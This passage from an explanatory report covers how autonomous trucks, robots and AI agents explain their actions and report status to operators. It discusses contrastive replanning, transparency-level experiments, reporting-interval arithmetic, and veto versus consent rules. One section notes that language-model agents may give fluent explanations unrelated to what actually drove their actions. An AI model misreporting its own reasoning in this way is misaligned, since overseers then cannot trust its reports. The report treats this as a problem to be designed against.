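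This method's big advantage is that the answer comes from the same tree that controls the agent. The answer can contain only what engineers put in the tree, but that can still be useful. If the third truck's answer is that the track is wide enough and quicker than turning back, the operator can see that mines played no part in the choice. The rest of the selected branch also shows what comes next. Winikoff leaves what-if questions for future research.

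Engineers can also provide stored answers for a machine without such a tree. *MIRIAM* (2018) presents a chat interface that lets operators ask autonomous vehicles about their plans, objectives, past activities and progress. According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), the interface regularly collects data from the vehicles' control software and stores them in a database. To explain why a vehicle behaves as it does, it uses a model that the developers built from explanations an expert gave aloud while watching videos of missions. In an example from *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019), an operator asks an underwater vehicle why it is spiralling up and learns that it is getting a GPS fix.

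This works with any controller, even one whose workings nobody can read. But an expert reconstructs the reasons, so a vehicle that spiralled up because of a jammed fin might get the same explanation as one that did so intentionally.

The evidence that MIRIAM helps operators is encouraging but limited. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report in *Keep Me in the Loop* that combining the chat with a visual display helped operators maintain situation awareness. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) says that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models (their understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked). The researchers measured this by asking people to rate statements about their own understanding before and after an explanation.

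### Summarising a learned policy in words

Some controllers do not store reasons for their actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and a machine that learns one by trial and error may store it as millions of numbers. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents algorithms that describe such policies in words and answer questions about them.

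For the third truck, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a list of statements that software can check, such as "the lane is blocked" or "the track is wider than three metres", with a phrase for each.
2. The software records many situations and what the truck did in each.
3. The operator asks when the truck leaves the road. The software gathers every situation in which it did so.
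4. It looks for the shortest combination of statements that is true in those situations and false in the others.
5. It puts the matching phrases into a ready-made sentence: "I leave the road when the lane is blocked and the track is wider than three metres."

To answer "Why didn't you wait?", the software compares the present situation with those in which the truck does wait, and reports the difference. It might report that the truck waits only for moving obstacles and that this obstacle is rubble, which is stationary.

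Hayes and Shah apply their approach to both hand-written rules and policies learned by reinforcement learning, and present it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. For example, if the answer were just "I leave the road when the lane is blocked", the operator would learn that width doesn't seem to affect the decision, which is alarming in a truck.

The summary describes when the truck does something, which isn't quite the same as why. If every wide track in the records was also dry, the records could not show whether width or dryness mattered, and the method would use whichever gave the shorter sentence. The summary is also limited to features on the engineers' list. A policy might respond to the colour of the ground, but no answer will mention colour if the engineers left it out.

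### Replanning with the operator's alternative

A third approach takes "Why A rather than B?" as a request to try B. Krarup and colleagues built a system that does this with ordinary planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It has six steps:

1. The operator selects a question about the plan, such as why it includes a certain action.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, for example that the plan must not include that action, and adds it to a copy of the planning problem.
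3. The original planner solves the new problem.
4. The system checks that the resulting plan is valid under the original rules.
5. It shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.
6. The operator accepts the explanation or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

In the main example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets around a warehouse. The plan has Tom prepare a shelf long before Jerry needs it. A user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In a new plan with that delay, Tom is still at the shelf when Jerry needs to unload, so Jerry has to wait and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late.

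Replanning without the choice in question is particularly useful at the blocked road. Suppose the operator asks why the third truck is taking the track rather than avoiding it. The planner rules out the track and finds that turning back would delay the delivery by 50 minutes. An operator who has heard about mines can then decide whether avoiding them is worth the delay, even though the truck's software has no information about mines. From a stored reason, the operator would learn why the truck chose the track but not how much delay the alternative would cause.

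The drawback is that the planner has to plan again. In tests on standard planning problems, Krarup and colleagues found that planning with the added constraint typically took less than four seconds longer than making the original plan, but in the worst case it took nearly two minutes longer. For 86 of 840 randomly generated questions, the planner found no answer within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems and six for the hardest. The operator can't tell from such a failure whether the alternative is impossible or just hard to plan.

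A worse plan also does not prove that the alternative is worse, because the planner may have missed a better plan. On the harder problems, many of the random questions led to better plans than the original, because the constraint happened to steer the search away from poor options. This is a good reason to let operators challenge a plan, and a reason not to take the planner's comparison as final.

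Some people who tried the system wanted more than a comparison. One asked for the logic behind a choice, and another for an explanation written as a sentence. Seeing that B leads to a delay often gives an operator enough to make a decision, but it can leave them unsure what A was meant to achieve.

### Language-model agents generate their answers

An AI agent built on a language model answers a question by generating text from the question, its instructions and whatever record of its work it has available. Operators can phrase their questions however they like, and will nearly always get a fluent answer to any of the five kinds of question. This improves on choosing questions from a menu, but the answer will be just as fluent when the model has nothing to base it on.

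A BDI agent's explanation comes from the tree that controls it, and a planner's comparison comes from a plan it has computed. A language model's text has no such connection to the robot's workings unless engineers build one. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without relevant logs, a language model may produce plausible sentences unrelated to what the robot did. In one remedy they describe, software stores the robot's logs in a searchable database, retrieves the entries relevant to a question and has the language model summarise them.

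Logs help most with questions about what happened. They help less with questions about why, because an entry may record that the truck left the road but not the reason. Operators also can't learn from logs what the truck can do. For questions about ability, Wachowiak and colleagues suggest a fixed list of abilities or a model that predicts which tasks the robot can achieve.

If a language model chose the action, as in an AI agent that operates a computer, its explanation is also generated text and may not match what led to the choice. Engineers might get better answers to what-if questions about such an agent by copying it, putting the copy in a simulated version of the situation and watching what it does. This is more like replanning than conversation. It would take longer than asking the agent, but the operator would see how the copy behaved instead of relying on the agent's prediction.

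In a truck with a conventional planner, the language model is probably best used only as a translator. It would turn the operator's question into a constraint, pass it to the planner and put the result into words. It could still mistranslate, so the operator would need to see the constraint as well as the answer.

### A test of contrastive explanations

If people want to know why a machine did one thing rather than another, contrastive explanations should help them more than full ones. Winikoff tested this in an online survey of 161 people and analysed the responses of 104, after excluding 30 who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent.

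Survey participants were randomly assigned to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three short scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one scenario, the robot mixes ingredients by hand. The full explanation gives the robot's two goals, making pancake mix and making pancakes, and adds that it has no mixer. The contrastive explanation gives only the missing mixer.

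People who read contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than those who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). (Elsewhere the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations.) But people who got no explanation gave median ratings of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from either group's ratings. In two of the six scenarios, people who got no explanation were also more confident than readers of full explanations that the machine had done the right thing. So contrastive explanations may have raised trust only compared with full ones.

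The results for understanding are weaker. After each of the six scenarios, people rated their own understanding on a single question, and their ratings were significantly higher with contrastive explanations in only one scenario (p = 0.04). Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about one time in four.

Some of the explanations were also poor. In one scenario, a drone with a low battery heads for a charging station, and the contrastive explanation is that it did this "instead of charging the battery because I was not at the charging station". That's true, but hardly anyone would have wondered about it. Readers preferred the full explanation, which mentioned the low battery. In two other scenarios, the full explanation says the drone is guiding a responder when it is delivering supplies. This looks like a mistake, and it may have reduced readers' trust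 in the full explanations.

Participants read explanations answering questions they hadn't asked, so the survey provides little evidence about querying itself. Someone who asks their own question can name the alternative they have in mind, as Winikoff recommends. The machines also behaved sensibly in every scenario, so higher trust in them was reasonable, but the survey didn't test whether a neat contrastive explanation would raise trust just as much in a drone that was making a mistake.

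### How easy it is to ask

An operator in the middle of a task can use an answer only if it arrives in time and leads to a better decision. Five measurements cover most of this:

- the time it takes to put the question
- the time to a usable answer, including the time to read it
- the number of follow-up questions the operator needs before deciding
- the share of the five kinds of question that the system answers correctly
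- whether the operator can then predict what the system will do next

Suppose the third truck will reach the track in 60 seconds, and the operator needs 8 seconds to type a question, 4 to wait for the answer and 10 to read it. Each question then takes 22 seconds. Asking two leaves 16 seconds to decide and redirect the truck. If the operator asks three, the truck reaches the track 6 seconds before the operator finishes reading the last answer. During this time, the operator is not supervising the other three trucks.

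Buttons for common questions would help a lot. If they cut the asking time from 8 seconds to 2, three questions would take 48 seconds. Replanning would add time. If the truck took 4 seconds to plan its detour, a contrastive answer might well take 8 seconds, and two questions would then take 52 seconds.

Shorter answers save time only if they don't provoke too many follow-up questions. Suppose a contrastive answer takes 5 seconds to read instead of 10, so that each question takes 17 seconds in total instead of 22. If a proportion f of these answers leads to one follow-up, which also takes 17 seconds, and the longer answers lead to none, the average time is 17 × (1 + f) seconds. This stays below 22 seconds as long as f is less than about 0.29. The drone explanation about not being at the charging station would probably prompt follow-ups more often than that, since the obvious next question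 is why the drone wanted to charge.

The share of questions answered has to count only correct answers. Otherwise a language model that fabricated every answer would get a perfect score, while a planner that reported it had found no alternative would lose points. Reporting a separate score for each kind of question would also make sense, because a truck that answers every question about its position but none about floods could still have a high average.

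The last measurement is the most important, but the studies of MIRIAM's explanations, Winikoff's survey and Krarup and colleagues' trial all relied on people's ratings instead. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) would be easy to adapt. Researchers pause a simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator about the situation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers research on autonomous ships, describes a simulator study that used SAGAT and found that voice-guided prompts improved novice navigators' awareness. The navigators received prompts rather than asking questions, so the result isn't evidence that querying improves awareness. To test querying, researchers could pause a convoy simulation just after the truck answers and ask the operator where the truck will go next.

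Operators can also ask many of their questions before the mission, when they are not under time pressure. CSET describes Squad X, a US military research programme that pairs infantry squads with uncrewed vehicles. The programme's experiments in early 2019 suggested that including the AI in planning and rehearsal was important so that soldiers could work out how far to trust it. Rehearsal is well suited to what-if questions. An operator who already knows how the trucks treat flooded tracks does not need to ask during the 60 seconds.

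### What the number of questions reveals

Software can log every question operators ask, but frequent questions, like other kinds of checking, do not necessarily indicate distrust. Operators may be curious, or the system's reports may have left something out.

The second study by Krarup and colleagues shows how a count of questions could mislead. Twenty volunteers used the replanning system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans with the differences highlighted, and half without. The group with highlighting asked more questions, an average of 5.1 per person against 3.7, and was more satisfied with the explanations. With ten people in each group, the difference in questions could easily be chance, but if it is real, the better interface prompted more questions.

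In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, people who felt more positive about robots thought it more important that a robot could answer their questions (the correlation was about 0.3). This finding is based on ratings of importance, not on the number of questions people asked, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting answers is mainly a sign of suspicion.

The content of the questions is probably more informative. People with little experience of robots devoted 23.3 percent of their questions to details of the task, compared with 15.7 percent for more experienced people. The experienced group asked more about potential problems and how the robot made decisions. Krarup and colleagues describe a similar shift in a project to automate drilling. At first, users mostly asked general questions to check that the planner's model was right. Once they trusted it, they kept asking questions,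 but about particular actions and possible alternatives.

Silence is even harder to interpret. An operator who asks the third truck nothing may be confident in it, may be dealing with a breakdown in the first truck, or may not have noticed that the third has stopped. These cases call for different responses, so a system that took silence as consent could send a truck down the track because its operator was too busy to question it.

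To judge an operator's calibration, it would be more useful to look at which detours they ask about than to count their questions. Suppose that out of 100 detours, 80 are sound and 20 are bad. One operator asks about 15 of the bad detours and 20 of the sound ones. Another asks about 7 bad ones and 28 sound ones. Both have asked 35 questions, but the first is better at picking out the bad detours. The first operator's d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, is 1.35, and the second's is zero.

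Operators' reactions to the answers matter too. An operator who overrides the truck whatever it answers probably distrusts it. One who lets it continue after a good answer and stops it after a bad one is using the channel as intended. If most questions are "Where are you?" and "Have you stopped?", they probably reveal very little about trust, and the obvious remedy is to have the truck report its position without being asked.

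## Continuous situation reports

When a truck reports its position without being asked, its operator doesn't have to request it. But each report takes a few seconds of the operator's time, whether or not they wanted to know. Engineers therefore have to decide what the reports contain and how often the truck sends them.

### Three levels of information

Several experiments on what to tell operators use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information a machine can give its operator into three levels. These roughly match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. At the blocked road, the third truck might send these reports:

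| Level | What it covers | The truck's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Halted at rubble. Due at the depot by 16:00. Proposing to take the eastern track." |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Turning back adds 50 minutes. Track is dry, wide enough and not too steep." |
| 3 | Projected outcome, and how uncertain it is | "Should rejoin the road in six minutes. One chance in ten of getting stuck." |

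In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. The levels of a report don't depend on each other in this way, so engineers can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

That would be enough on most roads, but at the blocked road only the level 2 report shows the operator that the planner didn't account for mines. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the laboratory's later work, describes the opposite case, in which a plan accounts for a constraint that the operator knows is unimportant. The operator can tell the machine to ignore the constraint only if the machine has shown its reasoning. So level 2 matters most when the operator has information the machine lacks, and engineers can't predict when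 that will be.

Chen and colleagues expected that having more information to read would increase the operator's workload. They thought software could offset some of this by calculating things like the chance of success for the operator. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because information showing that a machine is unreliable should lower trust in it. They wanted operators to accept the machine's correct plans and override its wrong ones.

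They also point out an error that is easy to miss when counting how often operators accept or override a machine. An operator may rightly reject the machine's plan but replace it with another bad one, for example by keeping the truck off the mined track but sending it over a weak bridge. The d′ measure would count that as a correct rejection.

### Three experiments

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model with 45 students. The students watched a small vehicle icon move along a set path on a map and answered questions about it. The vehicle was supposed to be travelling with a squad of soldiers. All the students worked through the same six scenarios, but three groups of 15 had different displays:

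- Group 1 saw the current state of the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications, each as a green, yellow or red icon.
- Group 2 also saw zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground might cause trouble, and zones where conditions were favourable.
- Group 3 saw all of this plus a forecast of the four icons at the end of the route and an indication of how certain each zone was.

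The 2018 review describes a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays, in varying order, while watching for threats. The first three displays added the levels one at a time, and the fourth added uncertainty. This design could separate the effects of projections and uncertainty, which Boyce and colleagues had combined in group 3.

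Participants in both experiments mostly watched. Those in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) had more to decide. They directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through a series of missions, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency.

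### Effects on trust

Boyce and colleagues measured trust with three questionnaires. The first was a version of the Jian checklist with eleven items scored from 1 to 7, which students filled in before and after the task:

| | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (current state) | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Group 2 (plus reasons) | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Group 3 (plus forecast and uncertainty) | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

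The change in trust differed between the groups (p = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two of them. Groups 1 and 3 were also nearly 7 points apart before anyone had watched the vehicle operate, a gap twice as large as the largest change in the table. Chance alone can produce gaps of that size in groups this small.

The second questionnaire, designed for robots, showed no significant difference in how trust changed (p = 0.68). Students filled in the third questionnaire only after the task. Groups 2 and 3 gave higher ratings on it than group 1, but they had also started out more trusting on the other two. Boyce and colleagues say their results are best treated as a pilot study, which seems right.

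Trust rose more clearly in the other two experiments. In the experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people trusted the robot significantly more when they saw all three levels than when they saw only the first or the first two. Showing uncertainty as well lowered trust slightly, but not significantly. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that trust did not rise further when the interface showed uncertainty. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust rose with the level of transparency.

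It's unclear whether these increases were a good thing. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people rated a robot as more trustworthy when it displayed its uncertainty and projected outcomes as well as its reasoning. The robot was no more reliable than before, so people had either trusted it too little at first or ended up trusting it too much. We can't tell which from trust ratings alone.

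The laboratory's expectations also seem to have shifted. In 2014, Chen and colleagues wrote that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. A year later, Boyce and colleagues, a team that included Chen, hypothesised that it would, and counted higher ratings as partial support. That is a reasonable hypothesis about how people behave, but it has little to do with calibration unless the experiment also varies how much trust the machine deserves.

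The 2018 review offers a more favourable explanation. When a machine shows where it is uncertain, people may learn to trust its ability to recognise its own limits, and so trust it more overall even if it is often wrong. The operator of the third truck would then relax when the truck reports a firm track and pay attention when it reports an uncertain one. To confirm this, researchers would need to measure trust separately for the machine's confident and uncertain reports, and check that the confident ones were right more often.

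### Effects on performance and workload

Boyce and colleagues measured performance by asking participants questions about the vehicle. On the question of why its resources had fallen, group 2 scored 86 percent, group 3 scored 79 percent and group 1 scored 31 percent. Group 1's display didn't show the cause, so the researchers left this question out when comparing all three groups. The result still shows that people took in the level 2 information.

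The three groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent on the four questions that the researchers used to compare them. The groups differed significantly on a combined test of the four questions (p = 0.014), but not on any single question, and averages this close are weak evidence that the extra information helped. Groups 2 and 3 did not differ on a larger set of questions that both could answer (p = 0.98).

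Group 3 seems to have ignored much of what it saw. When the researchers asked which parts of the display people had used or found useful, 12 of the group's 15 members named the icons for the vehicle's current state, and nobody named the forecast icons. Boyce and colleagues mention another study from their laboratory in which people with a lot of information also relied on the basics. On a small screen, a forecast that operators ignore is worse than no forecast, because it takes up space and engineers may assume operators have read it.

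Selkowitz and colleagues had better results. With all three levels of information, people understood the robot's reasons better than with the first two, and predicted its future state better than with less information. They answered questions about its current state about equally well in all conditions, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effects were modest, and the choice of display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in understanding.

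The better predictions are probably the most encouraging result for the model, though they don't show that people could tell a good plan from a bad one.

In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, performance improved with transparency. According to the 2018 review, Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that people using target-classification software classified more targets correctly when they could see how accurate and how uncertain its sensor information was. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, people seemed to find it less usable, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts.

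Neither Selkowitz and colleagues nor Mercado and colleagues found that transparency increased workload, and Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference. Boyce and colleagues' groups averaged 38, 37 and 41 on a standard NASA workload questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100. But with only 15 people in each group and such widely spread scores, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 18 points or more. Helldin and colleagues, however, found that participants decided more slowly and had a higher workload with greater transparency.

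Extra information can add nothing or a lot to an operator's workload, perhaps depending on how the display presents it and what else the operator has to do. Students who only had to watch a single vehicle had time to spare that someone supervising four trucks may not have.

In another paper from the laboratory, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that performance consistently improved across studies as agents became more transparent. The study by Boyce and colleagues does not fit that description, nor does the later experiment's finding that showing uncertainty brought no benefit. A fairer summary might be that reasons and projections usually help people understand a machine, while the benefits of showing uncertainty vary from task to task.

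### How often to report

Participants in these experiments could mostly look at the display when they chose. Messages that arrive one at a time are more demanding, and their minimum cost is easy to calculate:

share of the operator's time = number of trucks × reading time ÷ interval between reports

If each of the four trucks sends a level 1 report every 30 seconds and the operator takes 4 seconds to read each one, reading takes 4 × 4 ÷ 30, or 53 percent, of the operator's time. With one report per truck every three minutes, it takes 9 percent. A report with all three levels takes about 12 seconds to read, so sending one from each truck every 30 seconds would require 160 percent of the operator's time.

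Each report also interrupts the operator's other work. If the operator needs another 3 seconds after each report to get back to that work, the 53 percent becomes 93 percent.

Longer intervals between reports take less of the operator's attention but delay news. Suppose the third truck will turn onto the track 60 seconds after it stops. If it reports every 30 seconds, the operator will receive a report in that time. If it reports every three minutes, the chance of receiving one is one in three.

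Reporting on change avoids this delay, because the truck sends a message as soon as something happens. It also takes little of the operator's time when events are rare. If each truck has something to report once every ten minutes, level 1 reports take less than 3 percent of the operator's time. Reports with all three levels take 8 percent, slightly less than level 1 reports alone on a three-minute schedule. At that rate, engineers can replace scheduled level 1 reports with reports on change that include reasons and projections, without taking more of the operator's time.

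But changes tend to happen at the same time. A dust storm would affect all four trucks at once, and the operator would need 48 seconds to read four full reports when there was the most to decide. The software would have to put the most urgent report first, or combine them into one message about the storm. Engineers also have to decide how large a change is worth reporting. If the trucks reported every change of speed, they would send messages almost constantly.

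Reporting on exception goes further, in that the truck sends a message only when something falls outside set limits, such as a delay of more than ten minutes. This takes the least attention, but it depends on the engineers having foreseen what the operator needs to know. A detour along a dry, wide track might be within the limits, so the operator who has heard about mines would get no message about it, because the truck has no information that makes the detour unusual.

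Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust in alerts, a distinction they take from Meyer and colleagues. People show the first kind when they act on an alert, and the second when they take no precautions because there is no alert. Exception reports require a lot of the second kind, since the operator receives no message most of the time. The typical failure is what Chen and colleagues call an error of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not alert them to it.

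A shared display can reduce the need for messages. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which the size and opacity of an icon show a vehicle's time to target and its capabilities. If the operator could check all four trucks in one 6-second look, checking every 30 seconds would take 20 percent of their time instead of 53 percent. The operator could also choose when to look, but might forget to.

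### When silence is ambiguous

An operator who receives reports on a fixed schedule will notice when one is missing. If a truck reports only changes or exceptions, silence may mean that everything is fine or that the truck can't send anything.

Suppose that in any ten-minute period there is a 5 percent chance that the radio link is down and a 10 percent chance that the truck has a problem worth reporting, and that the two are unrelated. The truck reports only exceptions, and the operator has heard nothing for ten minutes. There are two ways this could happen:

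- The link is down, with or without a problem (5 percent).
- The link works and there is no problem (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent).

These add up to 90.5 percent, so the chance that the link is down, given the silence, is 5 ÷ 90.5, or about 5.5 percent. That is barely higher than before, so the operator learns almost nothing about the link from ten minutes of silence.

They do learn something about the truck, since the chance that it has an unreported problem falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. But the lower figure holds only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and an explosion could damage both the truck and its radio. If half of all link failures came with a problem, the chance of an unreported problem would be about 2.8 percent, five times as high.

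Engineers can remove most of this ambiguity with a heartbeat, a short signal that the truck sends every few seconds. Software checks for the signal and alerts the operator only when it stops, so nobody has to read anything while the link is working. If the heartbeat continues but the truck sends no reports, it has detected nothing to report, though something may still be wrong.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when communication fails during a task. They asked 22 people to search a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots. Participants scanned codes with a tablet, and half the codes called for a robot's help. Hidden experimenters controlled the robots, but no participant voiced suspicion of this.

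Communication worked throughout for half of the participants and failed between the third and sixth minutes for the others. The tablet reported a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot during that time got the message "Robot is unavailable". The robots continued on their own routes without helping.

People who had experienced the interruption reported significantly less trust than those who hadn't, and rated the robots lower for integrity and for acting as part of the team. They sent about 35 messages on average, compared with 12 in the other group, and took 2 minutes 13 seconds longer to finish. The researchers had thought that more messages might indicate uncertainty about the robots, but participants may simply have pressed the button again when nobody came, as one of them described doing.

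The interruption did not significantly affect how many tasks people completed with the robots. However, people couldn't do those tasks without a robot, so their willingness to use the robots may still have changed.

The experiment can't show how much of the fall in trust came from missing information. The robots stopped both responding and helping, so lower trust in them may have been justified. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing robots that come when called but send no messages with robots that explain why they can't come.

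In the interviews, some people thought the robots were being rude or selfish, while others thought they were busy with something more important. One participant first suspected a signal problem or a robot that could do only one thing at a time, but began to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. The message "Robot is unavailable" fits all of these explanations. A message such as "Link lost, robot continuing along the wall" would have taken a second longer to read and ruled most of them out.

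Some people partly regained their trust once the robots responded again. One said they would go back to only "half trust", because they now knew that a robot could cut out for a long time. This sounds like good calibration, because the robots had turned out to be less dependable than they seemed.

### When the robot replies

Extra messages can also cause problems. Wright and colleagues examined this in an experiment where 32 people each watched a simulated road while a robot searched a nearby building. When someone entered the area, the robot reported its assessment of what the person was doing and whether they were dangerous, and asked the participant to confirm or correct it.

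Fifteen people used the "directive" version, in which the exchange ended with the participant's answer. Another 17 used the "non-directive" version, in which the robot replied to the answer and could disagree. Everyone did the task once with light traffic, when something passed about every ten seconds, and once with traffic twice as heavy.

Traffic had the larger effect on how well people did the task. Across all 32 participants, the share of dangerous people they identified correctly fell from 90 percent in light traffic to 81 percent in heavy traffic (p = 0.002). Wright and colleagues attribute these figures to the directive group, but they match the averages for everyone. Overall accuracy was 82 percent in the non-directive group and 90 percent in the directive group, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

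The robot's reply did seem to slow people down when they were busy. In heavy traffic, the non-directive group took 6 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4 seconds in the directive group (p = 0.022). The non-directive group also blinked for longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher mental workload, although the two groups rated their overall workload similarly.

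Neither the style of communication nor the amount of traffic significantly affected trust or situation awareness. Wright and colleagues had expected that a robot that could contradict people would severely damage trust. But the trust result is weak evidence that style doesn't matter. The participants' answers made no difference to what happened in the simulation, so they had little at stake when the robot disagreed with them. The sample was also small, and the researchers estimated that their tests of identification performance had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

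The results suggest that the trucks should leave out replies that give the operator no new information. If the operator tells the third truck to stay off the track, the truck should confirm that it received the order, because the operator needs to know that. It shouldn't then take up time by repeating that its planner prefers the track, unless it has something new to add, such as a fuel shortage.

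### Sending or waiting to be asked

Relying only on queries would spare the operator unwanted reports, but in the earlier example each question took the operator 22 seconds, while a short report takes 4. If the operator would otherwise ask for a piece of information with probability p, waiting for the question takes 22 × p seconds of their time on average, while sending the report always takes 4. Sending it therefore saves time on average when p is above 4 ÷ 22, or about 18 percent.

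By this calculation, the truck should report that it has stopped, since most operators would want to know. It should probably not report its tyre pressure unless the pressure changes. The threshold depends on the interface. If buttons and shorter answers cut a query to 8 seconds, sending information unprompted would save time only if the operator would otherwise ask for it in at least half of cases.

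The calculation covers only the operator's time, and it assumes that people who need information will ask for it. An earlier study that Wright and colleagues describe suggests that they often don't. In 2003, Fong and colleagues had people guide a robot through a cluttered area, and the person and the robot could ask each other questions. Most people answered the robot's questions, some only after finishing what they were doing, but nobody asked the robot anything.

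Participants said they could tell the robot's state from its performance. The researchers asked participants why they hadn't questioned the robot, and the answers revealed misconceptions about how it worked. People with such misconceptions most need information but may see no reason to ask for it.

The best argument for sending information unasked is that operators don't ask about problems they have no reason to suspect. If the display shows a truck moving steadily, for example, the operator won't ask whether it has left the road.

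The argument for waiting until the operator asks is strongest for detail. A full account of how the planner compared three routes could take a minute to read, and few operators would want it every time. It makes sense for the truck to send a short report when something changes, listing the factors its planner considered, and to give the full comparison on request. The operator could read the list in a few seconds and notice that mines were not on it.

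If the truck sent everything, its messages would also be easier to ignore. Group 3 in the study by Boyce and colleagues had forecasts on the screen throughout and apparently didn't use them, whereas people who ask for a forecast will presumably read it.

### What the law requires operators to be shown

The US Department of Defense sets requirements for weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Status is level 1 information, and the requirement doesn't mention projected outcomes.

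Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, is broader. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. A bare level 1 report probably wouldn't meet these requirements, though the article leaves providers to decide what to show.

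These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which the National Law Review published in July 2026, an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

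Neither the directive nor the Act specifies how often a system must report. Neither would apply to the third truck, because the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

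## Telling the operator before acting

The third truck's operator needs to learn about the detour while they can still stop it. A notice before action fails if it arrives too late for the operator to respond, or if notices come so often that the operator stops reading them.

### Announcement, veto, consent and trial

"Telling the operator first" can mean four different things. Suppose the truck's software has selected the eastern track:

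- With an announcement, the truck states that it is about to take the track, and takes it. The operator can prepare for what comes next but can't prevent it.
- With time to veto, the truck states that it will take the track in 40 seconds, and goes unless the operator stops it.
- With consent, the truck states that it has selected the track, and waits until the operator agrees.
- With a trial without execution, the software works out the detour and shows the route, the time and the risk of getting stuck, but the truck stays where it is.

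A veto and a request for consent can use the same message and the same two buttons, but they have different defaults. If the operator doesn't answer, the truck goes down the track under a veto rule and stays on the road under a consent rule.

Which rule is better depends on the costs. Suppose a proportion b of the truck's intended actions are bad, a bad action costs H, and holding back a good one costs D. Each time the operator fails to answer, the veto rule costs b × H on average and the consent rule costs (1 − b) × D. Consent is therefore cheaper when

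H ÷ D > (1 − b) ÷ b

If one detour in 20 is bad, waiting for the operator's answer is better than going ahead without it only when a bad detour does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless wait. That favors waiting when the vehicle might hit a mine, but not when it might only scratch a door. How often the operator fails to answer affects how much the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is better.

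Waiting can also be dangerous, for example on a road where ambushes are common. The truck then needs a third option, such as driving back to the last safe place. Hobbs and colleagues mention similar software already used on spacecraft, which responds to a fault by keeping the spacecraft healthy while it contacts Earth for guidance on how to recover.

A trial shows the likely consequences of an action before anyone takes it, but does not settle who decides whether to go ahead. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for AI agents that operate a computer, accordingly lists plan preview separately from confirming a single step and from pausing the agent or taking over. A trial also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the truck's map omits the mines, the preview will show a clear track.

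### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long placed such arrangements on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised the best-known one, with ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. The table follows the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
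| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
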